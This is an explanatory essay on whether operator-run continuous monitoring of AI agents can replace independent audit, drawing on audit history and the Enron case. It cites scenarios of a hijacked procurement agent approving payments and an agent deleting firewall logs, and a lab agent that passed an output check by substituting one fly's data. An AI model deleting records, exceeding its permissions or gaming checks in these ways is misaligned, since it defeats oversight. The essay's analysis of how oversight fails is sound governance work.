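# Can continuous automated monitoring replace independent oversight of AI agents?

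## What monitoring does, what independent oversight does, and why they get confused

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out through other software, often without anyone approving each one. Most current agents pair a large language model with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The organisation that builds or runs an agent is its operator. Agents make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, so somebody has to check what they do.

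Software makes some of that checking easy. Telemetry is the automatically collected record of what a system does, including logs, transcripts, sensor readings and alerts. A second program can read the telemetry as it arrives and block anything that breaks a rule. This checks far more of the agent's activity than an auditor who visits once a year, and some people who work on AI governance want it to replace periodic audits. But the operator usually controls the agent, the telemetry and the program that reads it, so a clean report amounts to the operator vouching for itself.

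### A purchasing agent and the trail it leaves

Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent finds the company's order and the warehouse's note that the goods came in, then compares the three documents, which accountants call three-way matching. The agent releases the money if they match and otherwise raises an exception for a person to review.

This is only slightly ahead of what companies can already buy. Microsoft scheduled a public preview for January 2026 in which its Payables Agent does the same matching. The purchasing agent here pays without asking, whereas Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities in Tasks pane* describes people reviewing the Payables Agent's drafts and confirming steps.

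Security agencies already worry about agents with that much authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of an agent the company trusts.

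The purchasing agent's telemetry might resemble that of agents in Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software. Microsoft documents an entry each time someone creates an agent, changes its configuration or gives it a task. A configuration entry includes an identifier for the user who made the change, the AI model in use, whether the agent is on or off, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its instructions. Someone comparing two entries can tell when the instructions changed, but not what the new instructions are. A fuller trail would add the agent's reasoning, its calls to other software, its exceptions and its payments.

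Several parties can interfere with that trail. An agent with write access can delete logs. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The agencies therefore advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete records until a human approves it. These measures don't restrict the people who administer the logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that an operator with access to the host machine can rewrite ordinary logs afterwards, as can the company that provides the model.

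Filtering is harder to object to because operators have a legitimate reason for it. Agents produce enormous, repetitive logs, and someone has to decide what to keep. The record can also be switched off, or so Microsoft's documentation implies, since it has a separate page on enabling the sending of telemetry, which an administrator could presumably leave disabled.

Even a truthful record that nobody has altered can mislead if its coverage, the share of relevant events it includes, is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that was reading 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because the readings might have been partial. In 74 of those, the data stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the reading software's limit, so the records were genuine but covered only the first eight megabytes. Similarly, a log of the purchasing agent's payments could correctly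 record every payment from the company's main bank account and still miss those from a second account.

### Who owns the check

Continuous monitoring is ongoing automated checking that the operator's management runs and owns. Continuous auditing is ongoing automated checking by auditors, who report to someone other than the managers they are checking, usually the board. An independent audit is done by someone outside the operator. The split between monitoring and auditing follows *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, issued in September 2025 by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body.

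Monitoring, continuous auditing and independent audits can all use the same technology. Take a daily query that looks for two invoices with the same number. If the head of accounts payable runs it, that is monitoring. If the internal audit department runs it and reports the results to the board, that is continuous auditing. If an outside firm runs it on data the firm obtained itself, it is part of an independent audit.

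Independent oversight means checking and judgement by people the operator cannot direct, replace or deny evidence. Internal auditors work for the operator. An outside firm is more independent, but may still not be independent enough if the operator picks it, pays it and can drop it the next year.

A lot of the confusion comes from writers who sort these activities by when they happen instead of by who owns them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats monitoring as continuous observation and auditing as forensic analysis after the event. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, likewise separate "post-hoc auditing" from "real-time monitoring". The distinction is sensible for their purposes, but it reduces auditing to late monitoring, which a faster tool would make redundant. Sorting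 by owner shows whether the operator is checking its own work, and a faster tool doesn't change that.

Official definitions do little to separate monitoring from independent oversight. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, includes checks on legal compliance, and lists who should do the monitoring as an open question. The Australian Government's technical standard for agents recommends a "control tower", a single layer that monitors agents in real time, keeps the audit trail and produces compliance reports, for use by both business and governance teams. This is convenient engineering, but it puts the record, the check and the report in one system that belongs to the operator.

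### Six oversight functions

It helps to stop asking about "oversight" in general and split it into the work somebody has to do. For the purchasing agent, with invented figures:

1. Setting the rules: the finance director decides that the agent may pay up to £10,000 on a full match and must leave anything larger to a person.
2. Recording events: the system stores every invoice, match, exception, payment and change to the agent's instructions.
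3. Detecting and stopping breaches: a second program notices a repeat of last week's invoice with a new bank account on it, and holds the payment.
4. Testing the records and detectors: someone plants a fake duplicate invoice to see whether the alarm goes off, and compares the payment log with the bank's own statement.
5. Judging and reporting: someone decides whether forty missed duplicates amount to a failure of control, and tells the people who rely on the answer.
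6. Investigating incidents and confirming repairs: after £200,000 goes to a fraudster, someone establishes how it happened and later checks that the fix works.

Monitoring software is good at recording events and catching breaches. Most of the argument is about who does the other work.

### The case for replacement

Suppose the agent makes 3,000 payments a week, or 156,000 a year, and 20 of the year's payments go to a fraudster. An auditor who draws 60 payments at random has a less than 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 20. For a 50 per cent chance, the auditor would need to draw more than 5,000. Auditors do better than this in practice because they target risky items, but a program that examines all 156,000 payments avoids the sampling problem entirely. It can still fail to identify a bad payment.

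Monitoring can also act faster than an audit. An auditor who arrives in January may find a fraudulent payment from the previous March, when the money is already gone, but a monitor can hold the payment before it goes out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that irreversible actions need intervention while they are happening. It outlines a way to suspend only the steps that depend on the held action while the others continue. For example, an agent could keep paying other suppliers while one payment is held.

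People can't simply read the logs either, because agents can produce too much text for anyone to read across 3,000 payments a week. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birth cities lie farthest apart from west to east.

Emre Kazim makes the argument most forcefully, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He says that when failures happen at machine speed, human review can at best explain them after the damage is done, and that no serious technology leader regards a weekly review or a sampled audit as real oversight. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance tools. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, in *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum's 2026 annual meeting, call for a move "from point-in-time audits to continuous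 monitoring" so that operators can catch harm before it spreads. Banifatemi works for the technology company Cognizant, and the article recommends Cognizant's own monitoring framework. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but the points about speed and volume are still sound.

But neither piece argues outright that outside auditors should be removed. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga also want governments to build national centres for evaluating models. Kazim insists that AI systems must not monitor themselves, that humans should set the rules, and that logs should be tamper-proof. But he is separating two pieces of software from each other. He addresses his plan to chief information officers, who would commission both the overseeing AI and the agents it oversees. The operator would still own the whole arrangement, and Kazim doesn't explain why an outsider should believe its output.

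### Layers, or separation

One reply is that monitoring and audit need each other. In the IIA's view, managers monitor, auditors test the monitoring, and auditors can cut back their own overlapping checks where the monitoring is thorough and reliable. Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, an undated article, argues that assurance must become continuous and treats telemetry as increasingly the main source of evidence, but calls for independent reviewers to confirm that the telemetry is complete and reliable. Deloitte sells such reviews, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no commercial interest here, also recommend combining continuous monitoring, auditing and regular third-party reviews.

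The agencies also suggest running several independent monitoring systems that cross-check one another. This is good advice, but the monitors may be less independent than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing payments, so the figure may not carry over exactly.

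Passi and Singh also favour layers of oversight, since they find every oversight practice necessary and every one limited. Their best evidence comes from a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its final numbers fell within the test's tolerance, so it would have passed on the output alone. When the researchers went through its working, they found that it had used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. A purchasing agent could do something similar by matching an invoice to any open order with the right total. This is one task in one laboratory, and a better automated check might have caught the error. It is a good reason for somebody to look again, but it doesn't settle whether that person must come from outside. Passi and Singh also want organisations that deploy agents to require independent review and access to incident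 records.

The rival position is that a separate party must perform some functions, whatever the technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander, two computer scientists, argue that the highest level of independence requires "a change of principal, not of technology", where the principal is whoever controls the auditor. They also want a named human, never an AI system, to sign the audit opinion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine the two positions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want periodic deep audits, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. But they insist that the auditors be genuinely independent third parties, because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, so they too would gain from the arrangement they propose.

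The camps agree on most of this but disagree about re-performance, which means doing a check again from the original evidence instead of accepting the first checker's result. Deloitte expects assurance teams to stop repeating technical tests that automated controls have already run, and to examine the framework around those controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander want the auditor to redo the checks on which the opinion rests, and to treat any mismatch as a finding. With an honest and competent operator, Deloitte's approach costs less and probably loses little. But if an administrator at the purchasing company deletes forty exceptions from the log, the framework can still look excellent. To find the deletions, a reviewer needs records the company didn't produce, such as the bank's statements or the suppliers' own copies of their invoices.

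Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on three kinds of independence. Organisational independence is how far the checker is free of the operator's control, pay and reporting line. Technical independence is how far the checker avoids sharing models, tools and data connections, and therefore their faults, with the agent. A checking program built on the same model, for example, may be misled by the same hidden instruction in a supplier's note. Evidence independence is how well the records are protected from undetected alteration or invention by the agent or its operator. An auditor can be strong on one kind and very weak on another. For example, a regulator could appoint an auditor with a strong mandate, but if that auditor used the operator's own model to check the agent's own account of its actions, they would probably miss both the hidden instruction and the forty deleted exceptions.

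## Continuous auditing in companies: what was automated and who owned it

Companies have been deciding who should own automated checks for more than thirty years. The early systems monitored billing and accounting software, which was easier to monitor than an AI agent because it followed fixed rules. Even so, their builders found parts of an audit hard to automate. Ownership was also a problem, because auditors who build a monitor are in a poor position to evaluate it afterwards.

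### AT&T: a rule for the phone bill

One of the first continuous auditing systems was the Continuous Process Auditing System, which AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built for AT&T's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, first published in 1991) described it as a way to audit large real-time systems that left no paper to inspect.

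*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how the auditors used reports that AT&T's systems already produced for managers. Copies went over a data network to the auditors' own workstation, where software stored each report and extracted figures into a database. For billing, these were the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total dollars billed.

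The program then tested whether the figures fitted together. Vasarhelyi's example of a billing rule comes to this:

dollars billed = value of invoices received − value of invoices that failed checks ± change in the value of invoices held back

In an invented example, $10 million of invoices come in, $200,000 fail the checks, and the value of held invoices grows by $300,000, so the company should have billed $9.5 million. If the report shows $9.1 million, $400,000 is unaccounted for, and the program compares that gap with a threshold. The auditors had to set thresholds for each day or week because billing rises and falls with the season.

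A single total doesn't show where money went missing, so Vasarhelyi wanted a count at every stage. In his hypothetical system for billing long-distance calls, staff count the tapes of call records as they arrive. The auditor then counts messages and call-minutes, then dollars, and finally printed bills. The auditor also needs to know how one count normally converts into the next. A sudden drop in dollars per call-minute would suggest a problem in the pricing step.

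Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm, which determined the response. Minor alarms concerned faults in the auditing system itself. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers running the process. More serious alarms went to the auditor and triggered an "exception audit". The highest-level alarms warned both the auditors and senior management of a crisis.

The auditors owned the workstation, but its numbers came from the system they were auditing. If the billing software had left a group of customers out of every report, the equation would still have balanced. Vasarhelyi planned a later stage in which the auditors would place their own modules inside the system and follow individual transactions. These modules would have given them better evidence, but they were intrusive and could slow the system down. As one workaround, he suggested reading the traces that databases already keep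 for backup and recovery.

AT&T tested the prototype on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi thought that software could eventually repeat auditors' yearly tests every day and alert a person only when something looked wrong. People now propose a similar arrangement for AI agents.

### Siemens: how much of an audit is a rule

By 2005 the engineering company Siemens had a more pressing reason to automate its audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had tightened US requirements on companies' internal controls, and each audit of Siemens's SAP business software took almost 70 person-days, according to Walker's master's thesis *Continuous IT System Auditing* (2015), which draws on earlier studies. Siemens estimated that it could audit each site only once every two years.

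Siemens's US internal IT audit department ran a pilot with a group of researchers. Alles, Brennan, Kogan and Vasarhelyi published an account of it in 2006, which was republished as *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018). The pilot's software had read-only access to Siemens's business system. It tested controls, meaning the settings and permissions that limit what staff can do, rather than looking for bad payments.

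Password length is a simple example of such a setting. The auditor records the approved minimum, the program looks up the current one, and any difference raises an alarm. With thousands of settings across many systems, there can be more alarms than people can handle, and the researchers came to see preventing this as critical. They arranged alarms in a hierarchy and used people's roles to decide who received which alarms.

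Siemens initially estimated that it could automate 25 per cent of its audit actions. Once the team started work, it found that the figure was 68 per cent, according to Walker. This fits the researchers' conclusion that people greatly underestimate how much audit work can be turned into formal rules. But the 68 per cent is a share of actions, not of time, and the other 32 per cent could have taken up most of the 70 days.

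The team couldn't express the remaining work as exact rules. They had to redesign parts of the audit programme just to separate the steps software could perform from those it couldn't. For example, software can check whether one employee can both add a supplier and pay it. But if the local manager replies that the office has only two staff and no one else can do it, a person has to decide whether that reason is acceptable.

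A language model could attempt some of those judgements today, so the 68 per cent figure reflects the software of the time and could be higher now. Even with better software, companies would still have to decide whether the manager or the auditor can accept the excuse.

In July 2008, after a corruption scandal, Siemens announced a far larger monitoring project, covering purchasing and payments across 1,300 business units in 190 countries. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) quotes John Verver, a vice president at the software company ACL, who thought such monitoring might have spared Siemens the scandal. Verver had a product to promote, and his argument depends on executives acting on the warnings. Such warnings are little use if the executives already know about the suspicious payments.

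### Why adoption ran behind the forecasts

*Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) describes a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing and most of the rest planned to start soon. If those plans had worked out, nearly every large company would have been using it within a few years.

In 2013, Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* reported an online survey of 718 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, most of them in internal audit, finance or management. Only 9 per cent had both continuous auditing and continuous monitoring embedded across their organisations, although 83 per cent had at least considered them. The 9 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's 50 per cent, which counted organisations using any technique at all. Still, many companies had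 evidently tried something without making it routine. Respondents were again optimistic, and expected the share of organisations investing nothing to fall from 37 per cent to 19 per cent within two years.

Some large companies built substantial programmes. *Driving faster decisions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) covers the best described of these, at Hewlett-Packard. Managers there were worried about the number of manual accounting entries, so internal audit set up a dashboard that flagged entries made after the month-end deadline, entries under the accounts of former employees, and entries by staff outside finance. Other checks compared the spare parts HP sent to customers with the used parts that came back, since a missing or cheaper part might mean that an engineer was cheating on warranties.

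The same article cites PwC research on power and utility companies, where 57 per cent of chief audit executives rated continuous auditing as very important, up from 31 per cent in 2012. The article gives no sample size, and the ratings don't show how many companies used continuous auditing. All these figures are also more than a decade old. They explain why the early forecasts failed, but they are a poor guide to how many companies use continuous auditing now that AI can read contracts and invoices.

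About nine in ten respondents to the 2013 survey understood what the technology was for, so ignorance of the benefits doesn't explain the delay. The most common barrier, reported by 69 per cent, was knowing too little about the tools on the market. Many organisations also couldn't put a number on the benefits to justify the cost. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm that publishes Compact, advises clients on these projects and so has some interest in presenting the problem as a lack of know-how.

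Vasarhelyi warned in 1996 that the AT&T approach probably cost more to start than a traditional audit, because somebody had to describe the whole system to the software. He also doubted that most organisations had the data or experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. At HP, Brad Ames, a director of internal audit, said a restructuring could change managers' priorities and leave a project without its sponsors.

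It was also unclear who wanted continuous assurance. *Feasibility and Economics of Continuous Assurance*, a 2002 paper (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi 2018), argued that demand would decide whether it was adopted, and that nothing guaranteed that continuous checks would be cost-effective or even need to be continuous. That was probably right for a lot of ordinary accounting. The IIA still suggests checking purchase cards monthly, when the statements arrive, and payroll once per pay period. The case for paying for live checks is much stronger when an AI agent makes 3,000 payments a week.

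### A monitor that belongs to managers

Compact also describes a company that did install monitoring everywhere, after it was investigated for paying an estimated €14 million in bribes between 2002 and 2005. The company paid a €150 million fine, and the public prosecutor found that it had no effective internal control for detecting bribes. It then introduced 40 automated controls over purchasing and payment. Some checked for changes to suppliers' bank accounts or to the settings for three-way matching, and others checked for people who had posted both an order and its invoice.

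Each alert went to a second person, often the boss of whoever had triggered it, though some alerts went first to the person who had triggered them. If nobody dealt with an alert in time, it went to more senior people at intervals of, for example, 30 days, and finally to the chief financial officer.

Sending an alert first to the person who made the entry makes sense if most alerts come from honest mistakes, because that person can usually explain the entry fastest. It saved work, and most of the irregularities the system found were human errors. But a dishonest employee would learn immediately which transaction had been flagged and get the first chance to explain it. If the employee's boss was also involved, weeks could pass before anyone else saw the alert. The low number of frauds found is therefore hard to interpret. There may have been little fraud left, or the people committing it may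 have learned what the system looked for.

Staff could also create exceptions to stop similar alerts in future. Each exception needed approval, and internal audit reviewed them all once a year. In the process described, only that review let anyone outside management see what managers had decided to ignore. A bad exception could therefore keep payments from being flagged for up to a year before internal audit reviewed it.

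### When auditors rely on the managers' monitor

Internal auditors who find a monitoring system like this already running have to decide how much of their own work to drop. The IIA's September 2025 guidance lets them cut back on checks that thorough monitoring already covers.

The IIA suggests that auditors test the monitor before relying on it by reviewing the anomalies it has detected, how managers responded, and whether managers are determined to fix problems and keep them fixed. It also suggests reviewing the controls over the monitor itself, including its security, its day-to-day operation and the process for changing it.

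The guidance is not mandatory, and it says only that such checks "may be beneficial". An internal audit department could therefore follow it and still cut its own testing because the managers' monitor looks comprehensive, without ever establishing that the monitor works. This gives managers who dislike scrutiny a reason to buy a monitor that looks impressive.

The suggested reviews also have a gap, because examining the anomalies a monitor detected shows how managers respond to alerts but not which anomalies the monitor missed. For the purchasing agent, an auditor might find that staff resolved all 300 of last year's alerts promptly and sensibly, even though the monitor missed 40 duplicate invoices. To find those, the auditor would have to plant test invoices or compare the payments with the bank's records.

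The IIA is stricter about the data that auditors use in their own continuous auditing. It tells them to establish who can modify or delete the data, when it was last updated and whether it is complete, and to test it against other sources. It would be sensible for auditors to ask the same questions about the data feeding the managers' monitor. An auditor who accepts the dashboard without asking them relies on managers for both the check and the evidence.

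### When auditors build the monitor

Internal auditors have often built continuous auditing or monitoring systems themselves. In the 2013 survey, 85 per cent of respondents said that internal auditors had introduced such systems to their organisation. Auditors had experience with data and were tired of repeating the same tests. At HP, internal audit helped build the tools that compliance teams used, and trained those teams. Auditors doing ordinary fieldwork also had to propose three to five new indicators for managers to watch.

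This probably gave HP better monitoring than its managers would have designed alone. It becomes a problem a year later, when the auditors have to judge whether the monitoring is effective.

In the purchasing agent example, suppose an internal auditor writes a query that flags two invoices with the same number, and the accounts payable department adopts it and stops checking by hand. The query treats "1047" and "1047-A" as different invoices, so a supplier can get paid twice by adding a letter. When the auditor returns to test the query, they are likely to use the cases they thought of when they wrote it, and it will pass, so even an honest auditor may miss the flaw. If they do notice it, reporting it means telling the board that their own query allowed the double payments, though an honest auditor would still do so.

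HP's way of saving time when auditing software controls carries a similar risk. Auditors recorded how each automated control was set, and if the setting hadn't changed since the previous audit, they could reuse the old conclusion with minimal examination. They could therefore keep repeating a wrong conclusion for as long as the setting stayed the same.

The IIA says auditors may develop a technique and do the first round of testing, but should then hand the ongoing monitoring to managers. They should take care not to end up owning the monitoring, because that may impair their independence and objectivity. Compact makes much the same recommendation, and observes that managers tend to take over such systems in the long run anyway.

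Once accounts payable takes over the query, the auditor is no longer running the managers' controls for them, but the auditor still wrote the query. The supplier's trick with the letter still works, and the auditor's reputation is still at stake in the design. A colleague who had no part in building the query would be a better tester, and an outsider working from the original invoices would be better still. Laws stop outside auditors from auditing their own work for the same reason.

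Marks (2012), in *Should internal audit perform continuous auditing?*, reports a survey of internal audit heads in Germany. The great majority believed that internal audit should not use continuous auditing techniques, because it is management's responsibility to monitor controls. Marks got the result from the service provider that ran the survey, and does not name the provider or say how many people answered. The survey is therefore better evidence that some auditors make this argument than of how many agree with it.

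Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive who was working for SAP at the time, had some sympathy with them. He agreed that managers own the controls and are responsible for monitoring them. He also thought that much of what auditors called continuous auditing was a search for bad transactions, which was the managers' job. Finding a duplicate payment identifies one error, but gives only limited assurance that the control against duplicates will work next month.

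But Marks didn't accept that auditors should therefore stay out. He replied that their task is to give assurance on the most important risks as often as the organisation needs it, which may be very often for something like derivatives trading. In such cases, he wanted them to test the controls frequently. These tests don't have to involve software. For example, an auditor can confirm that an important control operates by attending the finance chief's monthly review of the accounts. Marks also wanted auditors to watch for changing risks, for instance by tracking a software company's credit notes at the start of each quarter, because a burst of them may indicate that the company had booked false sales.

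Marks's position is the stronger one, but it depends on managers monitoring transactions. If they don't and the auditors refuse to, nobody does. The IIA addresses this gap by telling auditors to do more detailed testing of their own where managers have no continuous monitoring.

### A log of the auditors

Even auditors who own none of the controls can give in to the managers they are checking. In 2002, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi raised concerns about the independence of the people providing continuous assurance. In 2004, after the collapse of Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, they proposed that a third party log and monitor what the continuous auditors did.

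They proposed software that, like an aircraft's black box, would record what the auditors did as they worked, including what they chose to measure and their dealings with managers. The third party would control the record, and the auditors could not edit it. Auditors already keep working papers, but they write those themselves and decide what goes in.

Suppose the purchasing company's auditors flag any mismatch above £50 between an invoice and its order. The finance director complains about the number of alerts, and the next day the auditors raise the threshold to £5,000. They may have a good reason, and the working papers may record it. With an outside log, a reviewer could see both thresholds and when the change was made, and ask the auditors to explain it.

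The proposal addresses a weakness in the AT&T and Siemens systems, which let auditors adjust their own rules. But the log captures only what passes through the software, so a private conversation would show up only through its effect on the settings. Someone also has to read the log and have the authority to act on it. The third party needs an income too, and if the company pays it and can replace it, it has the same reason to be accommodating as the company's existing checkers.

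## Company control reports with and without an outside auditor: the United States after Enron

The black-box proposal followed a failure by an outside auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the energy trader Enron for years before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded by tightening the rules on auditors' independence and requiring outside auditors to check managers' reports on their companies' financial controls. Small companies were exempt from the outside check, so researchers can compare companies where only managers assess the controls with companies where an outside auditor also checks that assessment.

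### Andersen's two jobs at Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the mid-1990s, so the same firm was doing both internal and outside audits. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on deals with partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen then audited the accounting for those deals. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, which cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

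Andersen's partners knew there was a risk. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Weeks after the meeting, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's audit after Enron complained about him.

The consulting work, which people usually blame, clearly made things worse. But Enron's auditor also earned $25 million a year from the audit alone, and it risked losing that money if it annoyed the client. A ban on consulting would have removed about half of the auditor's income from Enron, but the auditor would still have had an incentive to protect the audit fee.

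### What an auditor may no longer do

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits. These include bookkeeping, designing financial software, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management and recruitment, investment banking, and legal work. The firm can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them first. The committee consists of directors who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company.

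The committee also hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Before the Act, the executives whose accounts were being audited often did this in practice. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

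The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, applies general principles to cases the list doesn't cover. An auditor should not share an interest with the client or have a conflicting one, audit its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client.

An accounting firm that chose the £10,000 limit for the purchasing agent and built the program that flags duplicate invoices could not then audit a public company that used them. It would be testing its own program, and by choosing the limit it would have made a decision that belongs to managers. This is stricter than the IIA's advice, which lets internal auditors build a monitor as long as managers then take it over.

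The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a body to check the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress.

But the company still pays for its audit, and members of its own board still choose the auditor. A later field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

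The evidence that consulting fees usually damage audits is weaker than the Enron story suggests. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies buying relatively more nonaudit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. But in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the result for adjustments depended heavily on how researchers measured them.

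Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, looked instead at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no significant tendency for these companies to have paid their auditors more for financial software or internal auditing, two of the services Congress had just banned. They found some association between corrections and fees for miscellaneous other services.

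Enron is therefore good evidence that such conflicts can contribute to a disastrous audit, but not that they usually do. The ban may still be worthwhile, because a company can buy its software from another firm at little extra cost, and a failure on Enron's scale is extremely expensive.

### The same report, with and without an auditor's opinion

Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting and state in the annual report whether those controls were effective at the end of the year. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on them, called an attestation.

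Managers can't call the controls effective if the controls have a material weakness, meaning a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would go uncaught.

At the purchasing company, managers might test 50 of the agent's payments and conclude that three-way matching works. An attesting auditor would examine how the matching is done, choose payments to test and compare them with the original invoices and delivery notes. If the agent had been paying invoices without a delivery note whenever the warehouse system was down, the auditor might find out even if the managers had missed it or chosen not to report it.

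Exempt companies still need an outside audit of their accounts, but their auditors don't have to test the controls thoroughly enough to give an opinion on them. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding an outside audit of controls to an outside audit of accounts. An AI operator that relied entirely on its own monitoring would have no outside check at all, so the effect of removing every outside check could be much larger than any reported in these studies.

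The timing also complicates the comparison. Larger companies began filing both kinds of report for financial years ending in or after November 2004. Managers of small companies didn't have to assess their controls until December 2007, and the SEC kept postponing the outside auditor's attestation for these companies until Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010. Studies that use data from before 2008 are partly comparing companies that had both checks with companies that had neither.

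### Exempt companies differ in other ways

Exempt companies tend to be smaller and younger, and they often have too few accounting staff to divide the work safely. Their controls would probably be worse even if they all had attestations. The most recent figures come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies. Its categories depend mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

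| | Large companies | Mid-sized companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation required | Yes | Usually | No |
| Managers reported ineffective controls, 2021–24 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Managers reported ineffective controls in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Company later corrected a material error in its accounts for 2021–23 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The last row excludes recently listed "emerging growth" companies from the mid-sized and small groups. These companies are also exempt, and 14.7 per cent of them made such corrections. An accounting problem at special-purpose acquisition companies, which list on the stock market to buy another business, inflated that figure in 2021. The figure was 7.9 per cent in 2023.

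Two in five small companies admitted that their controls were ineffective, which doesn't fit a simple story in which managers hide problems unless an auditor is watching. But many didn't fix the problem. Among small companies reporting ineffective controls in 2024, 69 per cent had reported the same in each of the previous three years, compared with 30 per cent of mid-sized companies reporting ineffective controls. Small companies may not be able to afford repairs, or may feel less pressure to make them when no auditor returns to test the controls. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

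Small and mid-sized companies differ surprisingly little in how often they correct their accounts. This may be partly because many of the small companies have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simple and leave less room for error.

Where both managers and auditors reported on controls, the SEC found only two disagreements in its data. This near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of how much the auditors contributed, because it could mean either that they accept whatever managers tell them or that their testing changes what managers report. If an auditor finds a weakness in September, managers can fix it by December, and both will then truthfully report effective controls. If managers can't fix it in time, they will usually disclose it because they know the auditor will. SEC staff concluded in a 2011 study that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose weaknesses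 that managers had not disclosed before.

### Who had to correct their accounts

GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) compared how often exempt and non-exempt companies issued restatements (corrections to published accounts) from 2005 to 2011. Exempt companies restated at a higher rate in every year except 2005. On average they made up 60 per cent of all companies and almost 64 per cent of those restating, so their restatement rate was a little under a fifth higher than that of non-exempt companies. GAO described their share of restating companies as generally proportionate to their numbers, and did not adjust statistically for size or age.

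GAO also compared exempt companies that voluntarily paid for an attestation with those that did not, which is a closer comparison because both groups consist of small companies. On average, 7.5 per cent of the volunteers restated each year, against 8.9 per cent of the other exempt companies. But companies with good controls have more reason to volunteer, since they expect to pass. There were also few volunteers, so their restatement rate varied considerably from year to year. In 2010, 16 of 350 volunteers restated, a much lower rate than among the other exempt companies. In 2011, 23 of 299 volunteers restated, and the two groups' rates were nearly the same.

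The most relevant figure in the report comes from Audit Analytics, a data company, which in 2009 compared companies that had all declared their controls effective. The restatement rate was 46 per cent higher among those without an auditor's attestation. If 10 in every 100 attested companies restated, between 14 and 15 in every 100 of the others would have. The managers' declarations were less reliable when no auditor had checked them. Company size could explain part of the gap, because small companies are more likely to make mistakes even when their managers are honest.

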